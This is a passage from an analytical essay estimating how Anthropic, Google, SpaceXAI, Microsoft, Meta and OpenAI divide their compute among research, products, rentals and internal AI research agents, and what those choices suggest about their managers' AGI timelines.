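Anthropic's compute bill rose 78% to $9.86 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, while revenue rose 47%. About half of the bill was for short-term compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) says Anthropic bought the short-term compute because customer demand exceeded its existing capacity.

As Rijo reported, this purchase and $2 billion of donation charges were the main causes of the quarter's $567 million operating loss. If the same chips would have cost even 13% less than $5 billion on long-term contracts, using those contracts would have eliminated the loss.

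The premium makes it harder to work out the split, because a dollar of short-term compute buys fewer chips. Sacra gives Anthropic's total compute cost for the quarter but no cost of revenue, so we must estimate customers' use from sales. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back suggests customers' use of Claude grew by about 52%.

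Suppose that R&D had 66% of compute in the second quarter, that serving each customer took as much compute as before, and that short-term compute costs twice as much as long-term compute. The $5 billion then bought as many chips as $2.5 billion would have bought on long-term contracts. Together with the other $4.86 billion, that makes $7.36 billion of compute at long-term prices. Customers would have used $1.87 billion in the second quarter and $2.84 billion in the third. The remaining $4.52 billion, or 61%, went to R&D. Other premiums give different results:

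| Price of short-term compute, relative to long-term | R&D share of compute | Growth in R&D compute since the second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 68% | 63% |
| 1.5 times | 65% | 45% |
| 2 times | 61% | 23% |
| 3 times | 56% | None |

R&D probably still had more than half of the chips, but its compute may have grown much less than spending did. If Anthropic paid three times the long-term price, it would have spent $4.3 billion more than in the previous quarter without giving its researchers any more compute.

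These estimates leave out two factors that would move them in opposite directions. Anthropic's newest models need less compute for each task, which would leave more for research, although the company released them only in September. Anthropic may also have already had some short-term compute in the second quarter. Digitec guesses in *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) that costs jumped because temporary discounts on SpaceX's chips had expired. At the $1.25 billion a month agreed in May, the SpaceX contract alone would cost $3.75 billion every three months, or three quarters of the short-term total if Anthropic counts it there. If Digitec is right, part of the cost increase paid for chips that Anthropic was already using, and R&D compute grew even less than the table suggests.

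The premium could easily look like a change in priorities in later accounts. In the example with doubled prices, Anthropic would report an R&D share of 61% if it spread the cost of short-term compute over all its work. If it instead counted the expensive chips as a cost of serving the customers it bought them for, serving would cost $5.3 billion and the reported R&D share would be 46%, even though researchers would have the same chips.

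Anthropic's purchase of short-term compute suggests that managers were protecting R&D. In the same example, meeting all of the new demand without that purchase would have left R&D with $2 billion of compute, down 45% from the second quarter, and Anthropic paid a premium to avoid this. But an ordinary business would probably have done the same, because even at double the cost, each dollar spent on serving compute would have brought in about $3.40 at the first half's rate.

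The third quarter also casts some doubt on the claim that customers were still waiting. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $3.15 for every dollar it added to its compute bill between the first and second quarters, but by only $1.25 between the second and third. The higher price of compute explains part of the fall, and Anthropic may have used many of the new chips for research. Understanding AI (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may also be nearing saturation. Zvi instead thinks growth slowed temporarily because some customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI had released a strong competitor. He expects growth to recover in the fourth quarter.

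If demand was weak, giving chips to research cost Anthropic little revenue, so the large research share is weaker evidence of what its managers expect. Anthropic's price cuts are slight evidence of weak demand, because a company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to charge them less. However, The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it expects its use of short-term compute to keep increasing in the near term. Anthropic probably wouldn't plan to rent more of this expensive compute if many of its chips were idle. Demand probably exceeded compute for most of 2026, but by less in the third quarter than in the second.

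### Could Anthropic afford to give up its customers?

Anthropic might give customers compute simply because it needs their money. At the end of September 2026, it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had to pay $69.8 billion under its purchase commitments and leases within the next twelve months.

If Anthropic had stopped serving customers on 1 October and given all its chips to researchers, it would still have had to pay staff and other costs. Its operating expenses for the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. Excluding compute, the donation charges and share-based pay, they were about $4.6 billion, or $18 billion a year. Some of these expenses, such as the fees Anthropic pays to companies that resell Claude, would have ended when it stopped serving customers. The year would therefore have cost at most about $88 billion including compute, and Anthropic would have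 had at least $44 billion left at the end.

Its payments increase after that. The commitments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 total about $378 billion, an average of $9.7 billion a month. With other costs added, the remaining cash would have lasted about four more months, until early 2028.

Anthropic then sold shares in a public offering and in a private sale to six technology companies. The two sales raised $107.3 billion together, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders received a small part of this for their own shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion from the public offering went to Anthropic. With the $26 billion from the private sale, the company gained about $105 billion,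 enough to extend the hypothetical year without customers to about 25 months.

Anthropic could keep all its researchers and pay for all the compute it has ordered until about October 2028 without selling anything. Its money might last somewhat longer, because the compute payments probably start below their average and rise as suppliers deliver more capacity.

Existing contracts wouldn't take up much of its compute either. Sacra reports that customers had signed up for $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic hadn't yet delivered. If Anthropic earned as much revenue per dollar spent on serving customers as it did in the first half, delivering those services would take about $2 billion of compute, less than 3% of what it must pay for commitments over the year. Customers who pay by use often don't commit to future purchases, so this figure is a poor guide to how many would be angry if the service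 stopped.

A need for money therefore can't explain why managers who were confident that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027 would still serve customers. Managers who expect AGI in 2029, or who are unsure when it will arrive, do have that reason, because they must pay hundreds of billions of dollars before the end of 2030 and investors would be unlikely to provide it to a company that had given up its revenue. Other reasons for keeping customers, such as keeping their money from a rival, would apply to both groups.

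Anthropic's position was much weaker at the start of 2026. Business Today reports that it had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025. It then spent $18.8 billion on compute alone in nine months. Without customers or new investors, it would have had almost nothing left for salaries. It raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May, but investors were buying a share of a company with rapidly growing sales. The need for money therefore explains well why Anthropic served customers in early 2026, when we can calculate the split most reliably, but it explains less well why Anthropic still does.

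Anthropic's unspent cash is also evidence of when it expects AGI. At the end of September, before the share sale, it had $62 billion left after setting aside the $69.8 billion due within a year. Its operations had brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so it didn't need this money to cover current losses. If short-term compute cost twice the long-term price, $62 billion would buy enough to roughly double Anthropic's third-quarter compute for a year. Managers who were sure that AGI would arrive within that year, and that more compute would help them reach it first, should have spent the money.

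Anthropic may not have been able to buy much more compute, because it was already struggling to get enough capacity, as RTTNews reported. A sudden order for tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips would also push up the price of the remaining chips. But the company's other plans suggest that it expects the race to last beyond 2027. Nolan reports that it intends to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct, a programme of dedicated data centres. UA.News puts the payments under a five-year lease for this programme at $125.2 billion. Anthropic would care less about lowering its costs in 2029 if it expected the race to end in 2027.

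Anthropic's unspent cash is probably better explained by a shortage of chips and by bills due later in the decade than by restraint. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei did say that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. A company might leave money unspent for that reason if it expected AGI soon and was afraid of it. But Anthropic continues to order more compute, and Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

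## How do Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI divide their compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI own large numbers of chips, so they can let other companies use them as well as training models and running their own products. Google planned to give just over half of its AI compute to its cloud business in 2026. In mid-2025, Meta was using about half of its AI compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. SpaceXAI has rented Anthropic a data centre that held about half of SpaceXAI's chips. Outsiders know very little about how Microsoft divides its compute.

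| Company | Chips its AI laboratory used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | As a share of the company's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 32–40% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 43–54% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Nearly all |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Epoch AI estimated the chip counts, which include chips used for inference as well as research. The last column divides each count by the total number of chips the company owned, roughly 5 million for Google and 2.3 million for Meta. The higher percentages assume that a fifth of those chips were not yet running.

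### Three uses for the same chip

The logarithmic model used earlier also works for an owner with three uses for its compute. If a doubling of compute is worth the same in research, in the company's own products and in rentals, each use gets a third. If the prospect of AGI triples the value of a doubling in research, research gets 60% and the other two get 20% each.

Renting chips to a rival lab also helps the rival's research. Anthropic put at least 66% of its compute into R&D in the first half of 2026. If Google rents it 100 chips, Google's researchers lose the use of 100 chips and Anthropic's gain about 66. A Google manager who considers a chip gained by Anthropic's researchers as bad as a chip lost by Google's would therefore want to charge Anthropic at least 66% more than a bank renting the same chips. If Anthropic could have found half of the chips elsewhere, that minimum would fall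 to 33%.

A company that expects AGI soon might still rent compute to rivals, but it should charge them more or serve them last. If it does neither, its managers may not expect AGI soon. Or the company may own shares in the rival, have chips that its own researchers can't use well, leave the decision to a division with its own sales targets, or need the revenue to satisfy shareholders.

### How Google decides

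Alphabet, Google's parent company, has disclosed one figure for how it divides its compute. On the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said she expected "just over half" of Alphabet's machine-learning compute to go to Google Cloud in 2026. She repeated the estimate slightly less precisely at an investor conference in March.

Research gets less than half of Google's compute, because it shares what Cloud leaves with Search, YouTube, advertising and the Gemini app. A rough guess is 20% to 26%, assuming that Google DeepMind has 40% of the working chips and divides them as OpenAI did in 2025 or Anthropic did in 2026. That would still be 0.8 to 1 million chips, about as many as OpenAI's researchers had.

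In July 2026 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, whether the company's compute allocation had changed. He gave an order of priorities but no percentages, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. He said Google starts with what it needs to continue developing AGI at the frontier, then provides for Search, YouTube and Cloud. Within Cloud, running Google's own models for customers comes before renting out bare chips. Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers* took this to mean that AGI development explicitly outranks commercial use of the chips.

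Pichai's rule is weaker than that headline suggests. He said the amount reserved for AGI development depends on where the frontier moves, so Google seems to set aside enough to keep up with its rivals. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and needs 25 for AGI development to keep up, and a year later it has 200 and needs 45. Researchers choose first in both years, but products and customers get 80 of the 100 new units. A company that thought research compute would decide who reaches AGI first would also give its researchers most of the new units.

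Google may give its researchers more of its compute than this example implies. Pichai said that Google had begun its most ambitious training run yet, for Gemini 4, and was applying a lot of its compute to it. But he was speaking to analysts who doubted that Google could stay at the frontier, and he had just conceded that its models needed to improve at programming. So he had good reason to emphasise research, regardless of when he expected AGI.

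Ashkenazi described the process in more detail at the March conference (Alphabet, 2026). Her team adds up requests for compute from across the company and estimates what each would yield. It then tracks the results and considers moving compute if demand changes. She treats frontier models as a foundation for every other business. Google mostly uses TPUs, chips it designs itself, and she said that being able to move them to where they are needed was "incredibly important".

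This account makes it unlikely that Cloud rents out chips simply because it is a separate division with its own budget, since Google's top managers decide how much compute Cloud gets. The account also suggests that they value research mainly for what it adds to Search, Cloud and other products, as an ordinary business would, though a finance chief talking to investors would probably say that anyway.

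Google avoids some of the hardest choices about dividing its compute by renting capacity from other companies. It told investors in July that it would rent more as a "bridging strategy", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It had already agreed to rent chips from SpaceX. Pichai said the rented capacity was for some very large cloud customers, and that paying a high price for about six months was worthwhile if Google won contracts that would be profitable for years.

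Google could therefore protect both research and its largest customers by spending money. Ashkenazi warned that the rented chips would reduce Cloud's profit margin, but the effect was too small to see in the overall margin, which was 35.6% in the second quarter and about 36% in the third, calculated from the figures in IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Because renting cost so little, Google's decision to rent chips rather than take them from its researchers is only weak evidence of how highly it values research.

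### Why Google supplies its rivals

Epoch AI compares Google DeepMind with four other laboratories. It reports that Google has agreed to rent compute to three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The fourth, SpaceXAI, rents compute to Google.

Google's closest relationship is with Anthropic, as its supplier, investor, competitor and customer. In April 2026 the two companies agreed to add several gigawatts of capacity. Forlini lists Google as a source of $20 billion in potential financing for Anthropic.

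Google has also committed much of its future capacity to customers. At the end of June 2026, Cloud had a backlog of $514 billion in contracts that customers had signed but Google had not yet fulfilled. Google expects to earn more than half of this within 24 months, an average of at least $128 billion a year. That is more than Cloud's total revenue at the time, which was $24.8 billion in the second quarter, or about $99 billion a year.

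The backlog also covers services such as data analysis and security, so not all of it is AI compute. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Dean's forecast that 90% of Google's AI compute will go to AGI development by the end of 2027. Google could get near 90% only by adding chips much faster than it sells capacity, or by failing to honour its contracts. Anthropic warns its investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", so it doesn't regard the contracts as complete protection.

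Google's investment in Anthropic is the most obvious innocent explanation. Alphabet owns shares in both Anthropic and SpaceX, and Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*, credits these stakes with its record second-quarter profit. Ortutay (2026), in *Alphabet's SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates*, puts the gain at $98 billion, more than twice the $40.8 billion that Alphabet earned from its operations. These paper profits can reverse, and in the third quarter Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its equity investments.

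A stake of any size gives an ordinary investor a reason to help a customer grow, but in a race to AGI the stake must be large enough to make up for the investor's own lower chance of winning. Suppose that Google renting chips to Anthropic raises Anthropic's chance of being first by four percentage points, with one point coming from Google and three from other companies. Google breaks even if it owns 25% of Anthropic, because its share of Anthropic's gain then equals the point it lost. If all four points came from Google, it would have to own all of Anthropic to break even.

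So if Google expected a close race with Anthropic alone, its stake in Anthropic would be a poor reason to rent Anthropic chips. The stake makes more sense as insurance, because Google would share in the gains if it lost to Anthropic. Renting also makes sense if Anthropic could easily get chips elsewhere, since refusing would then cost Google revenue without slowing Anthropic much. Anthropic has other suppliers, but chips are so scarce that it would have struggled to replace several gigawatts quickly.

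Ashkenazi said in March that Google had ended several quarters in a row with more demand for Cloud than it could meet, so idle chips don't explain the rentals.

Pressure from shareholders may explain some of these choices. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more than it took in, its first such shortfall since 2004, and in the third quarter the gap grew to $9.1 billion. Its shares fell more than 10% after the third-quarter results, even though Cloud revenue had risen 103%. If Google had withheld chips from Cloud, it would have had to report slower growth to investors who were already nervous. But it also held $265.1 billion in cash and securities, so it could have tolerated their disappointment for a while if its managers had thought AGI was at stake.

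Google has also begun to sell TPUs outright. MarketBeat reports that Google planned to deliver them to selected customers' own data centres, and Ashkenazi expects most of the revenue from the current agreement in 2027. Google can't easily get these chips back if it later wants them for research. Pichai presented the sales as a way to satisfy customers while keeping Google's own data centres free for its models. That works if Google is short of buildings and electricity, but if it is short of chips, the sales leave fewer for its researchers.

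The long contracts and outright sales are fairly good evidence that Google's managers don't expect research compute in 2027 and 2028 to decide everything. They are weaker evidence about when those managers expect AGI, because someone who thinks AGI is two years away, but that several companies will reach it at about the same time, could sign the same contracts.

### SpaceXAI rents out Colossus

SpaceXAI makes the Grok models and belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. At the end of 2025 its two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s.

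In May 2026, SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 of those chips, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after two months at a lower rate, for a total of nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By October, further agreements had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029.

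SpaceXAI already had the least compute of the five laboratories in Epoch AI's comparison, with about half as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Moving 300,000 chips to Anthropic would have left it with about a fifth as much. At first sight, a company that expected AGI soon would refuse to do this.

But SpaceX was also training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, according to its share prospectus, as quoted by Willison. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX aimed to expand that site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which would bring its total with Colossus 1 to 1.7 million.

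We can roughly estimate how much of this would remain for Grok. The agreements after May add up to $75.5 billion, or about $2 billion a month if the payments run from November 2026 to the end of 2029. If the price per chip is the same as in May, these agreements cover about 480,000 chips, or more if the May deal included much of Colossus 2. Anthropic would then rent at least 780,000 chips in total, leaving at most 920,000 for Grok and Google. Grok could still end up with more than the 615,000 or so that SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. These estimates are very uncertain, because prices may differ between agreements and SpaceX will probably build more before 2029.

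The rental therefore probably slowed the growth of Grok's compute but didn't reduce it for long. The rental still needs an explanation, since SpaceX could have kept all the chips and increased Grok's compute faster.

Anthropic may well have paid enough to satisfy SpaceXAI, even if SpaceXAI expected AGI soon and wanted a surcharge of 33% to 66% for helping a rival. The rent was about $5.70 per chip-hour if the May deal covered only Colossus 1, or about $3.10 if it covered every chip that the two sites held at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's usual range is $1.50 to $3, which the price increases of early 2026 would have raised to about $2 to $3.90. Anthropic's rent could therefore be anywhere from just above the middle of that higher range to nearly double it. Epoch AI suspects that the premium was large.

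Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus put the cost of the first clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt. That figure probably covers the buildings and power supply but not the chips. The data firm PitchBook inferred from it that the rent would repay SpaceX's investment in under a month. That is hard to believe, because it would mean SpaceX had spent less than $1.25 billion on at least 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about $4,000 each, a small fraction of what such chips cost.

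SpaceX receives rent in cash, so it doesn't seem to be renting out compute to get a stake in Anthropic. Separate budgets are also unlikely to matter much in a company that Musk runs himself. Colossus 1's chips may have been less useful to Grok's researchers, because the site is older and SpaceX was training its main new model elsewhere. The researchers could still have used those chips for experiments.

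A better explanation is that SpaceX wanted to attract shareholders. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it signed the deal, and a large, steady customer made its prospectus much more attractive. The $15 billion a year from Anthropic nearly equals the combined 2025 revenue of SpaceX's space and satellite-internet businesses.

SpaceX, in fifth place, may also have thought it was unlikely to build AGI first. Research compute would then be worth less to it than to the leaders, who would pay more for its chips than it could gain by using them. Musk might also want Anthropic to beat OpenAI, which he co-founded and later sued. Both motives are compatible with expecting AGI soon, so the rental is only modest evidence that SpaceX's managers expect a long wait.

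### What the 90-day clause adds

Under the May agreements, either SpaceX or Anthropic could end the rental on 90 days' notice. A company that expects AGI soon would value this clause, because it could rent out chips now and take them back for the last stage of developing AGI.

The table shows how much the clause is worth to such a company if, as before, AGI has the same chance of arriving each month until it comes.

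| Median wait for AGI | Chance that it arrives during a three-year rental | Chance that it arrives within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 88% | 16% |
| 24 months | 65% | 8% |
| 48 months | 41% | 4% |

A landlord that expected AGI in a median of two years and signed a fixed three-year contract would have a 65% chance of AGI arriving while a rival was using its chips. With the recall clause, that risk would be much lower, as long as the landlord noticed AGI approaching at least three months ahead. The landlord would still lose the research it could have done on the chips before recalling them.

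The recall clause therefore makes the rental weaker evidence of long timelines. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 60% of companies in SpaceX's position would rent chips to a rival if they expected AGI to be far off, but only 20% would if they expected it soon and couldn't recall the chips. Someone who initially thought there was a 30% chance that SpaceX expected AGI soon should lower that estimate to about 12% after learning of the rental. If 40% of the companies expecting AGI soon would rent out chips they could recall, the estimate should fall only to 22%.

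The clause is little evidence that SpaceX expects AGI soon, though. Rental prices had risen about 30% in a few months, so any company renting out chips would have liked the chance to renegotiate. Anthropic also had a reason to want the clause, since it might find cheaper chips elsewhere.

SpaceX may also find the clause hard to use. Ending the rental would remove a large part of its revenue soon after it had sold shares based on that revenue. Anthropic can give notice on the larger set of agreements only after their initial periods end in early 2027. If the same is true for SpaceX, it can't take those chips back before spring 2027. Recalling them for Grok then, while Anthropic was still willing to pay a high rent, would be much better evidence than the clause itself that SpaceX expects AGI soon.

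### Microsoft and its partners

Microsoft can rent its chips to Azure cloud customers, use them to run the Copilot assistant in its office and programming software, or give them to its own researchers. Epoch AI says it doesn't know much about the size of Microsoft's own frontier research, and it leaves the company out of its estimates.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, about $17 billion in 2025, partly show how Microsoft divides its compute. Most of the money seems to have been for R&D, so Microsoft supplied a great deal of research compute to a company whose ChatGPT competes with Copilot.

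Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for Azure customers and in its own products. Going by Epoch AI's estimate, this extra compute came to about 440,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at most about 870,000. Neither figure is split between Azure customers and Copilot.

We can infer little about when Microsoft expects AGI from the compute it rents to OpenAI, because Microsoft benefits from OpenAI's research. It owns part of OpenAI and licenses its models, so when OpenAI trains a better one, Copilot improves too. In effect, Microsoft has paid another company to do much of its AI research. A manager who expected AGI in two years might be happy with that arrangement if the licence still applied after OpenAI built it.

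Microsoft has diversified further by investing in Anthropic, supplying it with compute and buying its models. This suggests its managers care more about having access to the best model than about building it. If Microsoft moved chips from these partners to its own laboratory, that would suggest it no longer trusted them to share their results, perhaps because it expected those results to become much more valuable soon.

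### Meta's choice between advertising and AGI

Meta's main use for compute other than AGI research is advertising. Its recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each Facebook and Instagram user sees, are large AI models that use the same kinds of chips as chatbots.

Epoch AI reports that outside analysts estimated Meta split its compute about equally between recommendation and frontier AI in mid-2025. Dean had estimated the AGI share at around 30% in 2024. If both estimates are right and measure roughly the same thing, the share rose by about 20 percentage points in about a year.

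It has probably risen since. Late in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hired leading researchers at very high salaries and promised his new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, "industry-leading levels of compute". The laboratory had not reached that level by the end of the year, when OpenAI had about 1.75 times as much by Epoch AI's middle estimates.

Taking chips from recommendation systems would reduce the advertising revenue that pays for the research. Meta has instead rented compute from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, in large deals that began in late 2025. Renting from Google means paying a rival, which suggests that Meta wanted more compute sooner than it could install its own. Meta may have been in a hurry because it expected AGI soon, or because it had fallen behind its competitors and wanted to catch up.

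Meta's split is potentially more informative than OpenAI's because advertising pays for Meta's research. But growth alone could change the split a great deal. Suppose that recommendation used half of Meta's 2.3 million chips at the end of 2025 and needs no more than that. If Meta's fleet triples, recommendation will take 17% of it and frontier AI 83%, slightly more than the 80% that Dean forecasts for the end of 2027, without Zuckerberg having taken any chips away from advertising. An outsider would learn more about his expectations if Meta gave researchers more compute even though this made its recommendation systems worse and reduced its advertising revenue.

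## How much compute goes to AI systems that do AI research?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much compute goes to AI systems that do AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for figures on what AI companies spend on running models for research and found none. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed how fast their internal use of their models is growing and what that use would cost at customer prices. A rough estimate from those figures is that Anthropic used about 1% of its compute to run Claude for its own staff in April 2026 and several times that share by September.

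The share of compute a company gives to AI systems that do AI research reflects its beliefs about AGI more directly than its total R&D compute does. Any company that sells AI models needs R&D to keep its customers, but research agents are most valuable if AI can speed up its own development, which is how many people who expect AGI within a few years think it will arrive.

AI agents can already do parts of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

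### Running the agents and running their experiments

When an agent tests a new training recipe by training small models, the training usually takes much more compute than running the agent.

A researcher with 2,000 chips for experiments, at $2 an hour each, uses about $35 million of compute a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that a researcher at the company's 90th percentile of agent use uses a little over $7,000 of inference a day. That is about $2.6 million a year at customer prices. For someone who did both, the experiments would cost about 14 times as much as the agents.

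People who expect automated research disagree about how the ratio of compute for experiments to compute for running agents will change as agents improve. Some think a company would still use at least five times as much compute for experiments as for running agents, and more if the agents don't need to think for long about each problem. In Dean's AI 2027 forecast, the ratio is about six to one at the end of 2027.

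The opposing argument is that cheap, fast agents would change which experiments a company runs. A company may learn more from many small experiments than from a few large ones, and with plenty of agents it can set up and analyse far more small ones.

Waiting for chips limits the gain, though. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish, agents that make the coding ten times as fast would cut a 100-hour job to 55 hours, raising output by about 80%. Researchers could wait less by choosing smaller experiments, and managers could give more chips to the people with the best ideas. Both changes would make experiments more productive but wouldn't necessarily reduce the total compute they use.

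A small share of compute for running agents therefore doesn't show that managers doubt AI can do research. If experiments use five times as much compute as the agents running them, a company whose agents did all of its research would still use only a sixth of its research compute to run the agents. A better measure would add the compute for experiments that agents start on their own, but no company reports that separately.

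### Anthropic's internal use of Claude

Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, cites the amended filing to report that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its monthly personnel costs (excluding share-based pay) in April 2026. According to the filing, the value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

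Internal use takes less of Anthropic's compute than these figures may suggest, because they are based on list prices, which are much higher than costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. If internal use costs about the same to supply, $100 of it at list prices takes about $15 of compute.

Anthropic's personnel costs for April aren't public, so we have to guess them. Zvi gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, and the filing describes a more than fivefold rise since the end of 2024. If headcount grew steadily, Anthropic had about 3,600 employees in April. If each cost $500,000 a year in cash, personnel costs were about $150 million that month. Internal use worth the same amount would have used about $22 million of compute, or 1.2% of an average month's compute bill in the second quarter.

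The September figure depends on how much of the 250-fold growth came before April. At a constant growth rate, internal use would have doubled every month, rising 8-fold between January and April. If it grew faster than that before April, it grew less afterward.

| Growth from January to April (assumed) | Value in September at list prices | Compute used in September | Share of Anthropic's compute | List value per employee per working day |
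|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | $4.7 billion | $700 million | 21% | $42,000 |
| 25-fold | $1.5 billion | $225 million | 7% | $13,000 |
| 50-fold | $750 million | $110 million | 3% | $7,000 |

The first row is hard to believe as a measure of staff using Claude, because the average employee, including salespeople, would be using six times as much as a researcher at OpenAI's 90th percentile did in August. The figure would be more plausible if Anthropic counts automated jobs that no employee supervises closely. Rai reports that Claude also generates and processes training data and runs evaluations and safety audits. If the total includes those jobs, part of the growth comes from work that AI companies already used models for before they had research agents. A share of 3% to 7% seems more likely, though the evidence for it is thin.

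The 15-cent figure is also uncertain. Anthropic earns less than the list price on much of what it sells, because many customers have subscriptions or discounts, so the cost per dollar of list price is probably below 15 cents. But employees may use large unreleased models that cost more to run. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said it made the September price cuts "while preserving our margins", so they probably didn't change the ratio much.

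List prices are a better guide to what Anthropic gave up. If customers were waiting to buy the same compute at list prices, using it internally in April cost the company about $150 million in lost sales, not $22 million. Giving up that much would be stronger evidence that managers valued internal use highly. But $150 million is an upper limit, because some of the waiting customers wouldn't have paid full price and some of the compute may have come from other research.

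### How close Anthropic thinks it is

Anthropic told investors that compute for internal use "compounds" gains, because each version of Claude helps to build the next. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Research hasn't sped up nearly as much. The Decoder reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

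Anthropic's research automation index is meant to measure AI-led research more directly. It rates how much of the company's AI R&D Claude leads under human supervision, and that share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution. The index also doesn't measure compute, and a task that Claude leads may use very little or a great deal of it.

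In the amended filing, Anthropic says it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The statement concerns future models. Anthropic has not found that any current model crosses the threshold, though it is still evaluating the data.

Companies tend to list every possible risk in a prospectus, since investors rarely sue over a danger that didn't materialise. "Soon" is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be in an internal plan. Still, many AI companies could have written a vaguer warning, whereas Anthropic made a claim that outsiders can check within a year or two.

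Anthropic also admitted that it hasn't always noticed past accelerations immediately and might miss a future one. If it does, its compute split may be slow to reflect the change, because managers who don't yet know that agents have doubled the pace of research have no reason to give the agents more chips.

Safety concerns may also hold the share down. Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. A company with this view might limit its agents' compute even if it expected AGI soon, while a less careful rival that expected AGI just as soon might not.

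### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system planned for 2028 would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

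The only compute figure attached to these goals is vague. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* says the intern was to run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (AI chips such as Nvidia's H100). Even 200,000 H100s, the low end of that range, would have been about 12% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. The article doesn't say whether the figure includes the chips used for the intern's experiments.

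OpenAI's usage figures suggest that running the agents takes far less. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, in which a few people use much more than the rest, the average is about $3,800. At that rate, 1,500 researchers (an invented number) would use $2.1 billion of inference a year. At the 52% gross margin OpenAI forecast for 2026, supplying it would cost about $1 billion, or 3% of the $32 billion OpenAI expected to spend on R&D compute that year. At $2 per chip per hour, $1 billion rents about 57,000 chips for a year, so a figure in the hundreds of thousands probably includes experiments.

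In *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI said that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have been below 1% at the start of the year. If it was about 3% in July, it was about 0.03% in January, and the increase took few chips from other uses.

OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew only about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI didn't explain the difference. Researchers may have moved to larger models that need more compute per token, or the token count may include other departments where use grew more slowly.

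By August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all night on a failed idea adds to the total. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

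OpenAI has moved significant resources to automated research, but probably only a few percent of its R&D compute. Its March 2028 goal is much more ambitious than the usage figures suggest. If managers believe in the goal, they should be giving agents a much larger share of its compute by the end of 2027, either to run the agents or to run their experiments.

### Would the feedback sustain itself?

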